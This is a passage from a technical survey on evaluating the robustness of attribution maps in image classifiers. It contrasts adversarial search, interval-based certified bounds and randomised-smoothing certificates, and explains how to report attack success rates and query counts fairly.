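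The changed-label search looks for the smallest discrepancy, so it gives an upper bound rather than a lower one. The true minimum is no larger than the smallest value found, but the search doesn't show how much smaller it might be.

This also affects comparisons between explainers. In SAFARI's worst-case ranking, an explainer can appear more stable simply because its maps are harder to search.

If 500,000 independent draws in a simple Monte Carlo test produce no failure, the probability that a random draw fails is below about six in a million, with 95% confidence. A genetic algorithm can't support this claim, because its candidates aren't independent. Neither method rules out a rare failure that an attacker could find.

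### Certified upper bounds

Ruling out every failure in the norm ball requires a proof. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, compute an upper bound on how much a gradient map can change. Their method works with intervals:

1. Replace each input value with the interval of values that the attacker may choose.
2. Pass the intervals forward through the network to bound the output of every unit.
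3. Pass intervals back through the gradient calculation to bound every entry in the map.

The resulting box contains every map that an attacker could produce within the limit. If all the maps in the box are similar enough to the original, no attack can succeed. The calculation takes about as much compute as four forward passes.

For the single unit ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (0.5, 0.1), if each input value can change by up to 0.02, the sum inside the brackets stays between 0.04 and 0.16, so the unit is always on and the map is always (2, 1). If each value can change by up to 0.05, the sum ranges from −0.05 to 0.25. The unit can then switch off, so the bounds on the two entries of the map widen to 0–2 and 0–1.

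In a larger network, the box may also contain maps that no input can produce. For example, the two terms of the score ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always cancel, so the true gradient is zero. Interval arithmetic treats the terms as independent, so if x can be positive or negative, it gives the gradient a range from −1 to 1. Such errors can build up from layer to layer. The method is sound but not complete, since it never certifies an unstable map but can fail to certify a stable one.

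There can be a wide gap between resisting an attack and being certified against it. Wicker and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make the gradient map of a network that classifies small chest X-rays resemble any of 20 targets, each a small square near a corner. The network with ordinary training resisted their gradient attack well, but their method couldn't certify it. Its explanations may have been stable, or a stronger attack might have succeeded.

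Wicker and colleagues reduced the gap by adding the width of the bounds to the training loss. This produced useful certificates, but accuracy fell by 3% on the X-rays and by 5% on colour images of skin conditions.

The method also requires the network's weights, which a black-box search does not need. The basic version requires each layer to be a weighted sum followed by an activation function that never decreases. It covers explanations based on the input gradient, but not LIME or SHAP.

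*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) approximates the change in the explanation with the first term of a Taylor series and computes the largest change that this term allows when the input change is limited in L2 norm. The approximation needs an explanation that changes smoothly with the input. For a plain gradient map of a ReLU network, the first term is zero almost everywhere, even if the map jumps nearby.

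### Certificates from queries alone

A tester without access to the weights can use randomised smoothing, which replaces a model's output with its most common output on noisy copies of the input. Akhondzadeh and colleagues explain that this output changes slowly whatever the model, so a tester can guarantee it for any input within a certain distance of the original. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to attribution maps in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*.

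The method adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 100 copies of an image and computes a map for each. In each map, it marks a chosen share of the pixels, such as the top 30%, as important. If it can establish that a pixel would receive the same mark in more than 75% of all noisy copies, it certifies that mark. Otherwise, it leaves the pixel uncertified. With these settings, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence for any change to the image with an L2 length below 0.10.

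At LIME's speed on CelebA, 100 explanations would take 74 seconds, compared with 103 hours for SAFARI's search. However, the certificate covers a much smaller change. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a change with an L2 length of 0.10, spread evenly, moves each value by 0.00026. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 7% of one brightness step. The largest change within SAFARI's CelebA limit has an L2 length of about 5.5, on a much smaller image.

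The certificate also applies to the smoothed map of important and unimportant pixels, not the original one, so a genetic algorithm could badly distort the original map without contradicting the certificate.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on 100 ImageNet photographs. At the input layer of ResNet-18, the method certified almost no pixels for plain gradients, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. It certified the most pixels for RISE, which averages the model's scores over random masks, and the second most for layer-wise relevance propagation. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation did very well at the network's last layer, but only because their maps there were nearly constant grids that barely depended on the image.

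If a search and a certificate use the same explainer, norm ball and measure of discrepancy, the true worst case lies between their results. With a danger threshold of 0.5, a search result of 0.3 and a certified bound of 0.4 would show that the explanation is safe within the norm ball. If the bound were 0.9 instead, the worst case could be above or below the threshold.

### Reporting a search fairly

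A query count reported without a success rate can make a weak method look efficient. Zarzecki and Arabas averaged the time to first success over successful runs only. In their CIFAR-10 test with a limit of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.1, an optimiser called INFO took an average of 1.0 iterations, compared with 15.4 for SHADE, and they describe INFO as query-efficient. But INFO succeeded on only 53% of the images, compared with 90% for SHADE. INFO had the same success rate without the penalty, when the starting noise seems to have caused every success. Its average was low because it almost never succeeded on an image unless the starting noise was already enough.

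A curve of the success rate against the number of queries avoids this problem. The rate is calculated over all images, so a failed search counts in the total but never raises the curve. The median over all images is the number of queries at which the curve reaches 50%. ZOO's targeted attack on ImageNet succeeded on only 18% of the images, so its median can only be reported as "more than the budget".

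Results from repeated runs with different seeds also need a clear definition of success. If each run has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 runs succeeds is 99.4%. Zarzecki and Arabas report 100 runs per image, but their CIFAR-10 success rates seem to count each of the 77 images once, and they don't explain how they combined the runs. An attacker who can make 100 attempts may care about the best one, but the query count should then include all 100.

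A random baseline should get the same number of evaluations as the genetic algorithm, as it did in SAFARI's comparison. It should also use the stronger kind of noise, which in the linear example meant setting every value to an edge of the allowed range.
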